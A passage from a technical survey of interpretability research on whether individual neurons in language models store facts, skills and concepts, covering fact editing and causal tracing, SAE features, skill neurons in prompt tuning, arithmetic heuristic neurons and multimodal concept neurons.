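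On average, the effects were largest in early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. ROME therefore edits layer 6 by default in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. But the location varied widely between facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts for which GPT-J gave the correct answer and found that many seemed to be in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

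If ROME works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best at the layer where tracing locates that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this by editing GPT-J at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

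There is one reason to be careful with these figures. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. However, the result was much the same for editing methods and goals that left more room for variation. Hase and colleagues tried four methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and five goals:

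- replacing the right answer with a false one
- making the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy
- making the right answer less likely
- making the right answer more likely
- making the model give the right answer even when the subject is noisy

Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most with the last goal, which closely imitates the tracing procedure. Knowing where tracing located a fact helped almost nothing even with the third goal, erasing the fact. The main result also held in GPT2-XL and for a second way of locating facts, which sets representations to zero.

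Hase and colleagues' suggested explanation is that information about the answer builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows which layers carry information about a fact in a normal run, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer.

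Other tests cast doubt on how specific tracing is. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) compared the layers that tracing picked for related facts and for facts in general. A score of 0 meant that related facts shared no more layers than other facts did, and 1 meant that their layers were identical. The score stayed below 0.6 when the comparison included more than five layers. The survey concludes that related and unrelated facts differ little, although a score near 0.6 would still be a noticeable difference. Meng and colleagues had proposed that middle MLP layers recall a fact and later attention layers copy it to the output, but Niu and colleagues did not find this pattern for grammar or for many facts.

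### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of storage

Editing a neuron can change a model's answer even if that neuron did not contribute to the original answer. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 2 logits, and twenty neurons contribute 0.1 each to this lead. Another neuron has an activation of 3 on the same prompt but affects neither word's logit. If a researcher changes this neuron's output vector so that each unit of activation adds 1 to the logit of "Rome", that logit rises by 3 and the model answers "Rome".

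Dai and colleagues' edits to BERT could have succeeded in the same way. Zeroing a neuron avoids this problem because it adds nothing new, but it shows only that the neuron contributes to the answer.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes a real case in which editing gave misleading evidence. Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier study, they used probes to choose the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to each head's output made the model's answers more truthful. Doing the same with 16 random heads worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect. This difference would normally count as strong evidence that the chosen heads were special.

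Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, instead of using a fixed vector. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to an edit that could use every head. When heads were edited one at a time, five of 24 picked at random matched the edit to the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

The study concerns attention heads and a general tendency to tell the truth, which may be easier to induce than one specific false belief. It still shows a weakness in comparisons with random neurons. Editing random neurons in BERT never produced the intended new answer, but those edits used a fixed formula, and a trained edit to the same neurons might have succeeded. To be good evidence of where a fact is stored, an edit should work better than the best edit of the same size elsewhere in the model.

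### Neurons compared with SAE features

If facts are spread over overlapping sets of neurons, SAE features might be a better unit for studying them. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with SAE features in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They selected neurons with an adapted version of the original attribution method, and selected the features that activated most strongly on each fact. The features in the table come from the residual stream just after an MLP layer. All figures are approximate.

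| Measure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Relative fall in the right answer's probability when all selected units are zeroed | 85% | 45% |
| The same, for a single unit | 60% | 20% |
| Interpretability score | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Private facts: questions the model could no longer answer | 80% | 65% |
| The same, for rephrased questions | 70% | 25% |
| Unrelated questions still answered correctly | 70% | 20% |

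For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini read three of the texts on which a unit was most active and then predicted the unit's activation on six other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The first two rows exaggerate the advantage of features. To zero a feature, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, minus that feature. A reconstruction is never perfect, so the answer's probability would probably fall somewhat even with every feature left in place. Zeroing a neuron doesn't introduce this error. A feature of the residual stream also combines the output of many earlier components, whereas a neuron adds one vector from one layer. Features of the MLP activations are a fairer comparison, though removing one can still alter many neurons at once. Their effect was only about 10% smaller than that of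 the residual stream features.

Chen and colleagues also tested how specific the units were. They collected the features and neurons associated with five relations, including employer and official language, and ran the model on sets of 2,591 facts, raising the share involving these relations from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. The features' average activation rose steadily with that share. The neurons were clearly active even at 0%, and their average activation hardly changed between 60% and 100%. Neurons chosen for particular facts therefore responded to many others, contrary to the second premise.

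The privacy test is the fairest comparison because both methods changed MLP weights. The researchers taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, and then tried to remove them by setting weights to zero. After the neuron-based edits, the models usually still gave the private answer when a question was rephrased, and most of their unrelated answers were damaged. The damage depends partly on how many weights each method removes, but the neuron-based edits were worse than the other method's edits at both removing the private facts and preserving the others.

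### What "stored" could mean

Defenders of the thesis can accept much of this evidence. One reply is that the neurons for Ireland's capital, for example, may contribute to the answer "Dublin" even if they also serve other facts and other neurons contribute too. Research from November 2026, covered later under whether a neuron has one meaning, fits this reply because it found that models recall facts through several readable paths.

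A layer can also store facts without having a separate neuron for each one. For example, a layer with two neurons might have to output the vector **p** for one fact and **q** for another. Suppose the neurons' activations are (1, 1) on the first fact and (1, −1) on the second. If their output vectors are ½(**p** + **q**) and ½(**p** − **q**), the layer outputs exactly **p** for the first fact and **q** for the second.

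Zeroing the second neuron makes the output ½(**p** + **q**) for both facts, so the output no longer distinguishes them. Doubling its activation on the first fact gives 1.5**p** − 0.5**q**, which favours **p** more strongly. The neuron therefore passes the zeroing and doubling tests for the first fact, yet it is just as important for the second. Neither neuron contains a whole fact, although the information is in the layer.

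Much of the best evidence that MLPs store facts concerns whole layers. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites the work on locating and editing facts as strong evidence that models store them in MLPs. It adds that, in several studies, the number of facts a trained model could store grew with its size at close to the best possible rate. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) builds MLPs that hold a given set of facts in a form that a transformer can use. Such constructions show that MLPs can store facts, but not that trained models assign each fact to a few neurons. Even one whole layer may be too small a unit. The forum post *But is it really in Rome* points out that Meng and colleagues' later method, MEMIT, edits facts more successfully when it changes several layers instead of one.

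Another reply is that a neuron "stores" a fact if it simply contributes to the fact's expression. This is close to Dai and colleagues' definition, and Niu and colleagues accept that the neurons they found are "spots with a high information concentration". Most of the criticism does not refute this weaker thesis, but the thesis no longer implies that a researcher can learn what a model knows by inspecting a few neurons, or delete a fact by deleting them.

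Researchers disagree partly because they conflate three claims about localisation: that a fact can be read from a few neurons, that changing those neurons' activations changes the model's answer, and that editing their weights replaces the fact. Hase and colleagues compared the second kind of localisation with the third, at the level of layers, and found almost no relationship. Few studies have compared either with the first.

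The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B are among the strongest evidence that single neurons store facts, since they passed both suppression and activation tests. Even so, such a cell might only identify the entity, while later layers supply the facts. To tell which, researchers would need to edit a cell to change one fact about its entity and check whether the model's other facts about that entity stay the same.

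## Skill neurons

Besides stating facts, language models perform tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) look for neurons that matter for a whole task. They define skill neurons as MLP neurons whose activations, after prompt tuning, are highly predictive of a task's correct labels. Based on further experiments, they argue that these neurons encode the skill the task requires.

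### Soft prompts and predictivity

Prompt tuning adapts a model to a task by training a soft prompt, a series of extra vectors that need not correspond to any word, while leaving the model's weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues put 127 of these vectors in front of each input to RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model similar to BERT. For sentiment tasks, they trained the vectors to make the model fill a blank with the correct label, "Positive" or "Negative". They then looked at each neuron's activations at the soft prompt positions, where attention can bring in information from the sentence.

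For a task with two labels, they score a neuron at one position as follows:

1. Average its activation over the training set. This is the baseline.
2. On new examples, treat an activation above the baseline as a prediction of one label and anything else as a prediction of the other, and compute the accuracy.
3. Take the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, because a neuron that is reliably low on positive sentences is as informative as one that is reliably high.

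A neuron's predictivity is its score at the best of the 127 positions, averaged over five separately trained soft prompts.

Suppose a neuron's baseline is 0.40 and its activations on six new sentences are these:

| Sentence | Label | Activation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish | positive | 0.9 | positive |
| I laughed all the way home | positive | 0.7 | positive |
| Not bad at all | positive | 0.2 | negative |
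| A dull, endless film | negative | 0.1 | negative |
| I want my money back | negative | 0.3 | negative |
| The plot makes no sense | negative | −0.1 | negative |

The neuron makes five correct predictions out of six, so it scores 0.83. A neuron with only one correct prediction would get the same score. If the best positions for the five soft prompts give 5, 6, 5, 5 and 6 correct predictions, the neuron's predictivity is 27/30, or 0.90.

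The score can't fall below 0.5, and with six sentences, a neuron unrelated to sentiment would by chance score 0.66 on average at a single position. Wang and colleagues used at least 2,000 examples per task, which limits this inflation from chance to a few points.

### One neuron compared with the whole model

The table compares the top neuron's accuracy with that of the full model after prompt tuning. It also gives the accuracy of the best neurons found with random, untuned soft prompts, and of the best in a model with random weights. Tweet and MNLI have three labels, so for these the researchers trained a small classifier on two neurons. All figures are percentages.

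| Task | Guessing | Random weights | Untuned prompts | Top neuron | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film review sentences) | 50.0 | 52.8 | 78.1 | 91.6 | 91.8 |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 50.0 | 58.0 | 76.7 | 92.0 | 91.6 |
| Tweet (sentiment of tweets) | 33.3 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 33.3 | 32.2 | 39.8 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
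| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 50.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 | 86.0 | 85.7 |
| AG News (business or sports) | 50.0 | 62.7 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| DBpedia (company or athlete) | 50.0 | 60.9 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 |

On six of the seven tasks, one or two neurons came within about two points of the full model. On IMDB, the top neuron did about as well as the 2017 sentiment unit, though it needed a trained prompt. On the seventh task, Tweet, the neurons scored 56.0%, 14 points below the full model. Even that score may overstate their ability, because the random-weight model scored 48.3%. Its score did not vary between trials, probably because its classifier always chose the most common label.

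*On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (Ackermann and Ohmer, 2023) replicated the result in RoBERTa-base and also found skill neurons in the encoder of T5-base. In both models the most predictive neurons tended to be in the upper layers.

### What adding noise shows

To test whether the model's performance depends on these neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise (mean 0, standard deviation 0.1) to the neurons' activations, starting with the most predictive neurons and working down the ranking. On every task, accuracy fell much further than when they added noise to neurons in random order.

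Adding noise to a neuron measures how sensitive the output is to it, not whether the model depends on it. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 0, but each unit of activation would add 20 logits to the lead of "Positive". Zeroing the neuron changes nothing, yet noise of size 0.1 typically moves the lead by about 2 logits. The model could depend completely on another neuron whose activation is 0 on negative sentences and 3 on positive ones, but the same noise would hardly disturb it.

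Ackermann and Ohmer's experiment is a useful complement because they zeroed the neurons instead of adding noise. Activations are much larger in T5 than in RoBERTa, so the same noise would have affected the two models differently. Zeroing the most predictive 1% to 15% of neurons lowered accuracy much more than zeroing random ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair in T5, since many random neurons would have been inactive anyway. Also, 1% of RoBERTa-base's MLP neurons is about 370, so the evidence that skill neurons are necessary comes from zeroing hundreds or thousands at once, even though the striking prediction results needed only one or two.

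Both studies also found that similar tasks have similar skill neurons. Neuron rankings correlated more strongly between two sentiment tasks than between a sentiment task and a topic task. Adding noise to the top neurons for SST-2 or IMDB also hurt accuracy on Tweet.

The overlap has limits. Ackermann and Ohmer tested adversarial versions of three tasks, in which small edits to the text mislead models without changing the right answer. In T5, the neuron rankings on the original and adversarial data correlated at 0.57 to 0.84. In RoBERTa, the correlation was close to zero, and almost every neuron seemed to predict the adversarial labels better than the model did. They suggest that the model may not rely on some highly predictive neurons. Luck probably explains part of the neurons' advantage over the model, because the adversarial datasets are small. With 150 examples, an unrelated neuron could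 score close to 60% at the best of 100 prompt positions, while RoBERTa's accuracy was below 50%.

### Pre-training and pruning

Wang and colleagues conclude that skill neurons most likely form in pre-training rather than in prompt tuning. Prompt tuning doesn't change a neuron's weights, which leaves open whether the neuron already distinguished the labels before tuning. The table suggests that this depends on the task. With untuned prompts, the best neurons already separated business from sports almost perfectly and sentiment fairly well. On MNLI they were only 6.5 points better than guessing, so most of the predictivity there appeared only after prompt tuning.

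The skill neurons matter beyond the particular prompts that Wang and colleagues used to find them. In models adapted by training small added layers or only the bias terms, instead of by prompt tuning, adding noise to these same neurons also hurt performance more than adding noise to random neurons.

They also used the ranking to shrink the model. In the top nine layers, they kept the 2% most predictive neurons for a task, about 61 per layer, and fixed the rest at their baseline activations. Because fixed neurons add a constant vector, which can be merged into the bias terms, the model shrank to 66.6% of its original parameters and ran about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on a single CPU. Accuracy fell by 6.8 points on MNLI, 4.7 on QNLI, 4.0 on IMDB and 2.5 or less on the other sentiment tasks, but barely changed on the topic tasks.

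This comes close to testing sufficiency, since attention and a few hundred upper-layer neurons were enough for most of the accuracy. But Wang and colleagues trained new soft prompts for the pruned models, and these prompts could have compensated for some of the missing neurons. A comparison with a random 2% of neurons would show how much the choice of neurons mattered.

### What a two-label task can show about a skill

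If a task has only two labels, any signal that separates them looks like the skill. A neuron that separates articles about companies from articles about athletes may only be responding to the topic. QNLI is more demanding because the model has to compare a question with a sentence, which a single neuron can't do unless earlier layers have already combined the relevant information. A neuron that predicts the label with 86% accuracy may therefore reflect an answer that earlier layers have mostly computed, which would also explain why such neurons tend to be in the upper layers.

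Wang and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanation that the neuron rankings mostly reflect which words the model has to produce. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with random words and trained the prompts again, the rankings for different answer words had an average correlation of 0.87.

Their evidence that skill neurons don't respond to keywords is less convincing. They listed the words whose vectors were most and least similar to the input weights of the top SST-2 neuron, and concluded that these words don't convey sentiment. But the least similar words include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", which are negative, and this neuron is more active on positive sentences.

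One way past the two-label problem is to compare examples within a task. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, replaced the label with an auxiliary metric, which can be any number computed for each example. They trained soft prompts for Qwen 1.5 1.8B and ranked neurons by the correlation between their activations and the metric. They tried three metrics:

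- In open-ended generation, the metric recorded whether a question-and-answer pair written by GPT-4 called for spatial reasoning or metaphor. The top neuron's activations differed clearly between the two.
- In an inference task, it recorded whether an example invited a particular shortcut, which is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. The ten strongest neurons had correlations of at least 0.43.
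- In multiple-choice arithmetic, it was the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. This required no labels for skills.

In arithmetic, the ten examples with the lowest activations of one selected neuron were all multiplications whose answer could be identified from the last digit alone. For example, 56,510 × 52,373 must end in 0, and only one of the answer options does. The researchers had not been looking for this shortcut, and a plot confirmed that the neuron's activations differed between questions that allowed it and questions that didn't.

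Zhao and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and leave causal tests to future work. A neuron that separates spatial questions from metaphors could be responding to vocabulary, since spatial questions contain words like "box" and "table". The last-digit neuron may respond to questions that allow the shortcut without helping the model use it.

### Arithmetic as many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) described one skill, arithmetic, in much more detail in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama-3-8B, which represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token. By patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers from layer 16 of 32 onwards then write the answer.

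They patched individual neurons in these layers and found that the top 200 per layer, about 1.5%, were enough for the model to compute correct answers with the layers' other neurons held at their average activations. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it, so even addition and subtraction rely on partly different sets of neurons.

Most of these neurons followed simple numerical rules, which the paper calls heuristics. One neuron in layer 24 activates on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and its output vector promotes numbers in that range. Others respond to the remainder after division by some number, to a pattern of digits, or to two equal operands. Several rules together can pick out an answer that no single rule can. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, a second does the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third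 for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The numbers 158, 168 and 178 satisfy the first two rules, but only 158 also satisfies the third, so its logit increases the most.

An automated procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of rule. A neuron counted as a match if the rule predicted at least 60% of the prompts that activated it most.

Two ablations tested whether the rules matter. In the first, the researchers zeroed all neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts where that type's rule applied, and generally by less on other prompts. In the second, they chose the neurons separately for each prompt, using only the rules that its numbers satisfied. Zeroing these lowered accuracy much more than zeroing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. This is a stricter control than random neurons from the same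 layers, because the comparison neurons also do arithmetic. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

The rules also help explain errors. Llama-3-8B had more matching neurons on average for prompts it got wrong than for those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less to the logit of the correct answer. On this account, a large set of neurons performs subtraction, with each neuron carrying out a small part of it.

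*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) instead divides the skill into groups of neurons for separate digit positions. In one example, the model is computing 347 + 231 = 578. Replacing the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773 changes the answer to 573. Only the units digit changes, which is good evidence that the group is specific to that digit.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons do arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked neurons separately for each format in three Llama-3 models and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. Holding these shared neurons at their average activations sharply reduced the signal for the correct answer, while holding the same number of random neurons at their averages had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons active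 in the later layers preserved nearly all of the signal for addition and subtraction. The earlier layers and all attention heads remained intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only in combination with those components.

They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With at most 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. But late-layer neurons in a successful run already promote the right answer, so copying their activations may just transfer that answer. The experiment shows that the same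 neurons can set the answer in either format, but it is weaker evidence about why the original run failed. Only 31% of the shared neurons fell under exactly the same types of rule in all three formats.

### Skill, fact, topic or answer format

A neuron that matters for arithmetic could be involved in recalling stored facts, in processing text about numbers, or in producing a number as the answer. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) compared these possibilities in GPT-J, using "neuron" for one of the 4,096 output dimensions of an MLP layer. It took the 400 most important dimensions for each task and measured how many they shared:

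| Comparison | Shared dimensions |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic in numerals and in number words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and retrieving a number from the prompt | 22% to 23% |
| Arithmetic and factual questions | 9% to 10% |
| Two random rankings | 9.8% |

The overlap with factual questions is no greater than chance, so these dimensions don't help with recall in general. Number retrieval also requires a number as the answer, but its overlap is less than half the overlap between the two forms of arithmetic. Producing numbers therefore explains some of the shared dimensions, but not most.

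Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, made similar comparisons for MLP neurons across 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. They then patched these neurons while the model did a different task, replacing their activations with those from a slightly altered problem with a different answer, such as 86 + 16 instead of 86 + 15. The table shows the average loss of accuracy.

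| Neurons selected for | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Neurons from another domain are a demanding control because they are known to matter for something. The results could still reflect topic, since physical problems mention objects and social ones mention feelings. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which can represent such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Han and colleagues also report that similarity of meaning alone doesn't explain the neuron overlap between tasks.

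Answer format is harder to rule out, because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples followed by a third case to label. Some of the neurons these tasks share may help process the template. Tasks in different domains also shared an average of 3.0% of their combined set of neurons, compared with about 0.05% for random sets of the same size. Some neurons presumably help answer questions of any kind.

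Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, looked for neurons that help with a task and neurons that hinder it. To avoid selecting neurons that favour one letter, they shuffled the options of multiple-choice questions, as Chen, Dejl and Toni had done, and added up each neuron's scores over three versions of every question. In Llama-2-7B, zeroing the helpful neurons and doubling the harmful ones, 100 in all, lowered accuracy on four tasks by an average of 51.4% of its original value, while changing random neurons had almost no effect. Some of the selected neurons were common to all four tasks. On sentiment, accuracy fell by 66.9%, to 33% or less, not far from the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model may have lost its ability to judge sentiment or only its ability to choose an option.

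The same ambiguity affects tests of mathematical reasoning. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one attention head from a 7-billion-parameter model reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 68.8% to 1.4%. The paper draws no conclusion because the model might have stopped producing readable answers. Of three random heads removed for comparison, two changed accuracy by less than 2 points each and the third lowered it by 45.4 points.

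Neurons whose removal hurts a skill more than removing random neurons does may still not be specific to that skill. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes "keystone" neurons whose removal reduces mathematics scores to 0, while removing equally many random neurons does limited damage. But the model's other abilities collapse too, so these neurons are not specific to mathematics. *Math Neurosurgery* (2024), which studied individual weights rather than neurons, also tested other abilities. It found a set of weights whose removal wiped out performance on competition mathematics but largely preserved general knowledge and reading comprehension. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) compares reasoning with factual recall in its tests of "value neurons", whose activations track how likely the model is to succeed. It describes its evidence as preliminary, partly because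 retraining the probe used to select these neurons might give a different set.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) provides the most tightly controlled comparison, using a transformer that solves Sudoku. The researchers chose 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit, and mean-ablated the final-layer neurons associated with one of those cells. The logit for that cell's digit fell by 11.4, while the logit for the other cell's digit rose by 0.66. Both placements follow from the same rule, on the same board and in the same answer format, so neither general damage nor a change of topic or format can explain the difference. The result also shows that a skill neuron can be narrow enough to apply a rule to only one cell.

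## Concept neurons

A concept neuron responds selectively to a meaning, however the text expresses it. For example, a concept neuron for the metal lead activates whenever the text concerns the metal, under any name, while a neuron that activates only on the token "lead" detects a word. The two are easy to confuse because most text about a concept also contains the usual word for it.

Telling them apart requires texts that contain only the word or only the meaning. The table shows how each kind of neuron should behave if the concept is the metal.

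| Text | Detector of the word "lead" | Concept neuron |
|---|---|---|
| The roofer melted the lead. | active | active |
| Paraphrase: The roofer melted the metal with the symbol Pb. | inactive | active |
| Another language: Le couvreur a fait fondre le plomb. | inactive | active |
| Indirect mention: The roofer melted the metal that shields people from X-rays. | inactive | active |
| Another sense: The roofer's horse took the lead. | active | inactive |
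| Related concept: The roofer melted the copper. | inactive | inactive |

Without the last row, a neuron for metals in general would look like a neuron for lead. Most published studies run only part of this test.

### Expert units

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, searched ten language models for single units that detect a concept. They defined 1,641 concepts using Wikipedia sentences in which one keyword is labeled with its sense in WordNet, a dictionary database. Each concept has 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and a similar number that don't. The units come from all four linear layers of a transformer block, including two in attention. GPT2-large has 414,720 such units, and four ninths of them are MLP neurons.

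Suau and colleagues ranked the sentences by each unit's highest value anywhere in the sentence, then computed the unit's average precision, which is the area under the precision-recall curve. One can approximate this area by finding, for each sentence with the concept, the share of sentences up to and including that one that contain it, and averaging these shares. If only the first, second and fourth sentences contain the concept, the result is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.92. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit unrelated to the concept scores about the share of all sentences that contain the concept. Suau and colleagues call the best detectors expert units.

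The concepts are of two kinds, which differ in their negative sentences. For the 1,344 "sense" concepts, the negative sentences don't contain the keyword, so a detector of the word "chair" would get a perfect score on chairs as furniture. For the 297 "homograph" concepts, the negative sentences contain the keyword in another sense, such as a chair at a university, so a word detector would do no better than chance.

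The units did much worse on homographs. In GPT2-large, 202 of the sense concepts (15%) had a unit that scored at least 0.997, but only 10 of the homograph concepts (3%) had a unit that reached even the lower threshold of 0.985. No model had such units for more than 17 homograph concepts. Many apparent concept detectors may therefore be word detectors. Neither kind of concept tests whether units respond to paraphrases, because every positive sentence contains the keyword.

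Larger groups of units did reflect meaning. For each concept, Suau and colleagues took the highest-scoring 1% of units in RoBERTa-large, about 2,200. They measured the overlap between two concepts as the number of units in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The group for "chair" as furniture overlapped most with the groups for "table" (0.46) and "bed" (0.36), while the group for "chair" as a professorship overlapped with those for "fellow" (0.37) and "director" (0.30). Random groups of this size would overlap by about 0.005. But sentences about furniture also share vocabulary and a topic, so these units may respond to the topic rather than to chairs.

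### Forcing a concept into generated text

In a second paper, *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021), Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff tested whether expert units influence what a model writes. While the model generated text, they held each of the top *k* units for a concept at the unit's average value on sentences containing that concept.

GPT2-large continued the prompt "Once upon a time" while some of its units for "bird" were forced. With 40 units forced, the continuation mentioned no birds. With 60, it mentioned "an invasion of house sparrows", and with 80, ancestors who rode on "chicken-like air wings". With 200 units (0.048% of the total), it ended by repeating the word "bird".

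Forcing the units for a single sense of "lead" produced text that fit that sense. The units for being ahead in a race produced a sentence about starting at the front and reaching the podium, and the units for the metal produced one about nickel, zinc and copper. Neither continuation contained the word "lead", so forcing the units did more than make the keyword more likely. However, there is only one example for each sense, and the one for the metal is barely grammatical.

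The researchers measured the effect more systematically with gender. They gave GPT2-medium 1,037 openings that mention an occupation, such as "The nurse said that", and increased *k* until the model was equally likely to continue with "she" or "her" as with "he" or "his". This took a median of about 15 units when they forced the concept "woman" and about 4 when they forced "man". Openings with a strong initial bias needed more. Most of the openings that needed over 20 "man" units were about nurses, while "warrior" and "priest" were among the occupations that needed over 20 "woman" units.

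The text was still fairly fluent when the two pronouns became equally likely. Its median perplexity, measured by another model, was 69.5 for "woman" and 64.6 for "man" (lower values mean more predictable text). FUDGE, an alternative method that adjusts the output probabilities with a separately trained network, had perplexities of 85.4 and 83.3 at the same point. Making two pronouns equally likely is a much smaller change than producing a story about birds, which may be why so few units were enough.

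As a control, Suau and colleagues forced other groups of 30 units for two of the openings. The top 30 units raised the probability of the intended pronoun more than lower-ranked groups or ten random groups did. But some units ranked between 91 and 150 had more effect than units ranked above them, so the best detectors of a concept aren't always the best units for producing it. Setting expert units to zero did not effectively remove a concept from the text, so the units can be sufficient to induce a concept without being necessary for it.

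### Multimodal neurons

The best-known concept neurons are in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, using one network for images and another for text. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied these neurons in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. The neurons are in the image network, which in the version they studied is convolutional rather than a transformer. They respond to a word only when it appears in an image.

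The idea of concept neurons came from neuroscience. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported single neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person. One responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry as Catwoman, drawings of her and her written name, but not to other famous actors, according to Bau Lab's course notes *Neuron Interpretation*. Goh and colleagues found a similar neuron for Spider-Man in CLIP. It responds to photographs of someone in the costume, comics and drawings, and the written word "spider". They contrasted it with an older image network's person detector, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them.

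This comparison shaped later work because it gave a standard for what counts as a concept. The same neuron has to respond to forms that have almost nothing in common on the surface. The Spider-Man neuron meets that standard well, but it also responds to real spiders, so it is less selective than its name implies and seems to cover a loose group of ideas connected with spiders. Similarly, Goh and colleagues found no neuron just for Jennifer Aniston, but they found one for the television series *Friends* that responds to her.

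OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the study, describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Activating this neuron could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The researchers often controlled such neurons by adding text to the picture. The text also affects many other neurons, so this is weaker evidence about a single neuron than setting its activation directly would be.

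Some concepts seemed to have no neuron. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. The information didn't appear to be split between simpler neurons for "California" and "city" either. They suspect it is stored as a direction across many neurons or in some more complex form.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked for similar neurons in GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. They connected it to an image encoder and trained only a single linear layer, which converted the encoder's output into vectors that GPT-J could take as input. These vectors didn't correspond to words describing the picture. GPT-J translated them into words in its deeper layers, where the researchers found neurons that each responded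 to a particular kind of visual content and promoted related words.

"Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers" ranked GPT-J's neurons by a linear estimate of each one's effect on the image caption, then checked which words each neuron's output vector promoted. Changing these neurons systematically changed the captions. GPT-J's own weights stayed fixed, so the neurons must have promoted those words before the model received any image.

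This doesn't fully show that the neurons represent concepts. Training adjusted the linear layer until the captions were good, so the layer may have learned to activate whichever neurons promote the right word.

### Sparse probing

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) asked how many neurons it takes to detect a given feature of a text. They trained sparse probes, which are classifiers that can use at most *k* neurons. If a probe with *k* = 1 is accurate, a single neuron is a good detector of that feature. They varied *k* from 1 to 256 and scored the probes on text they had not used for training. The study covered more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features fell into ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages, compound words and facts about people.

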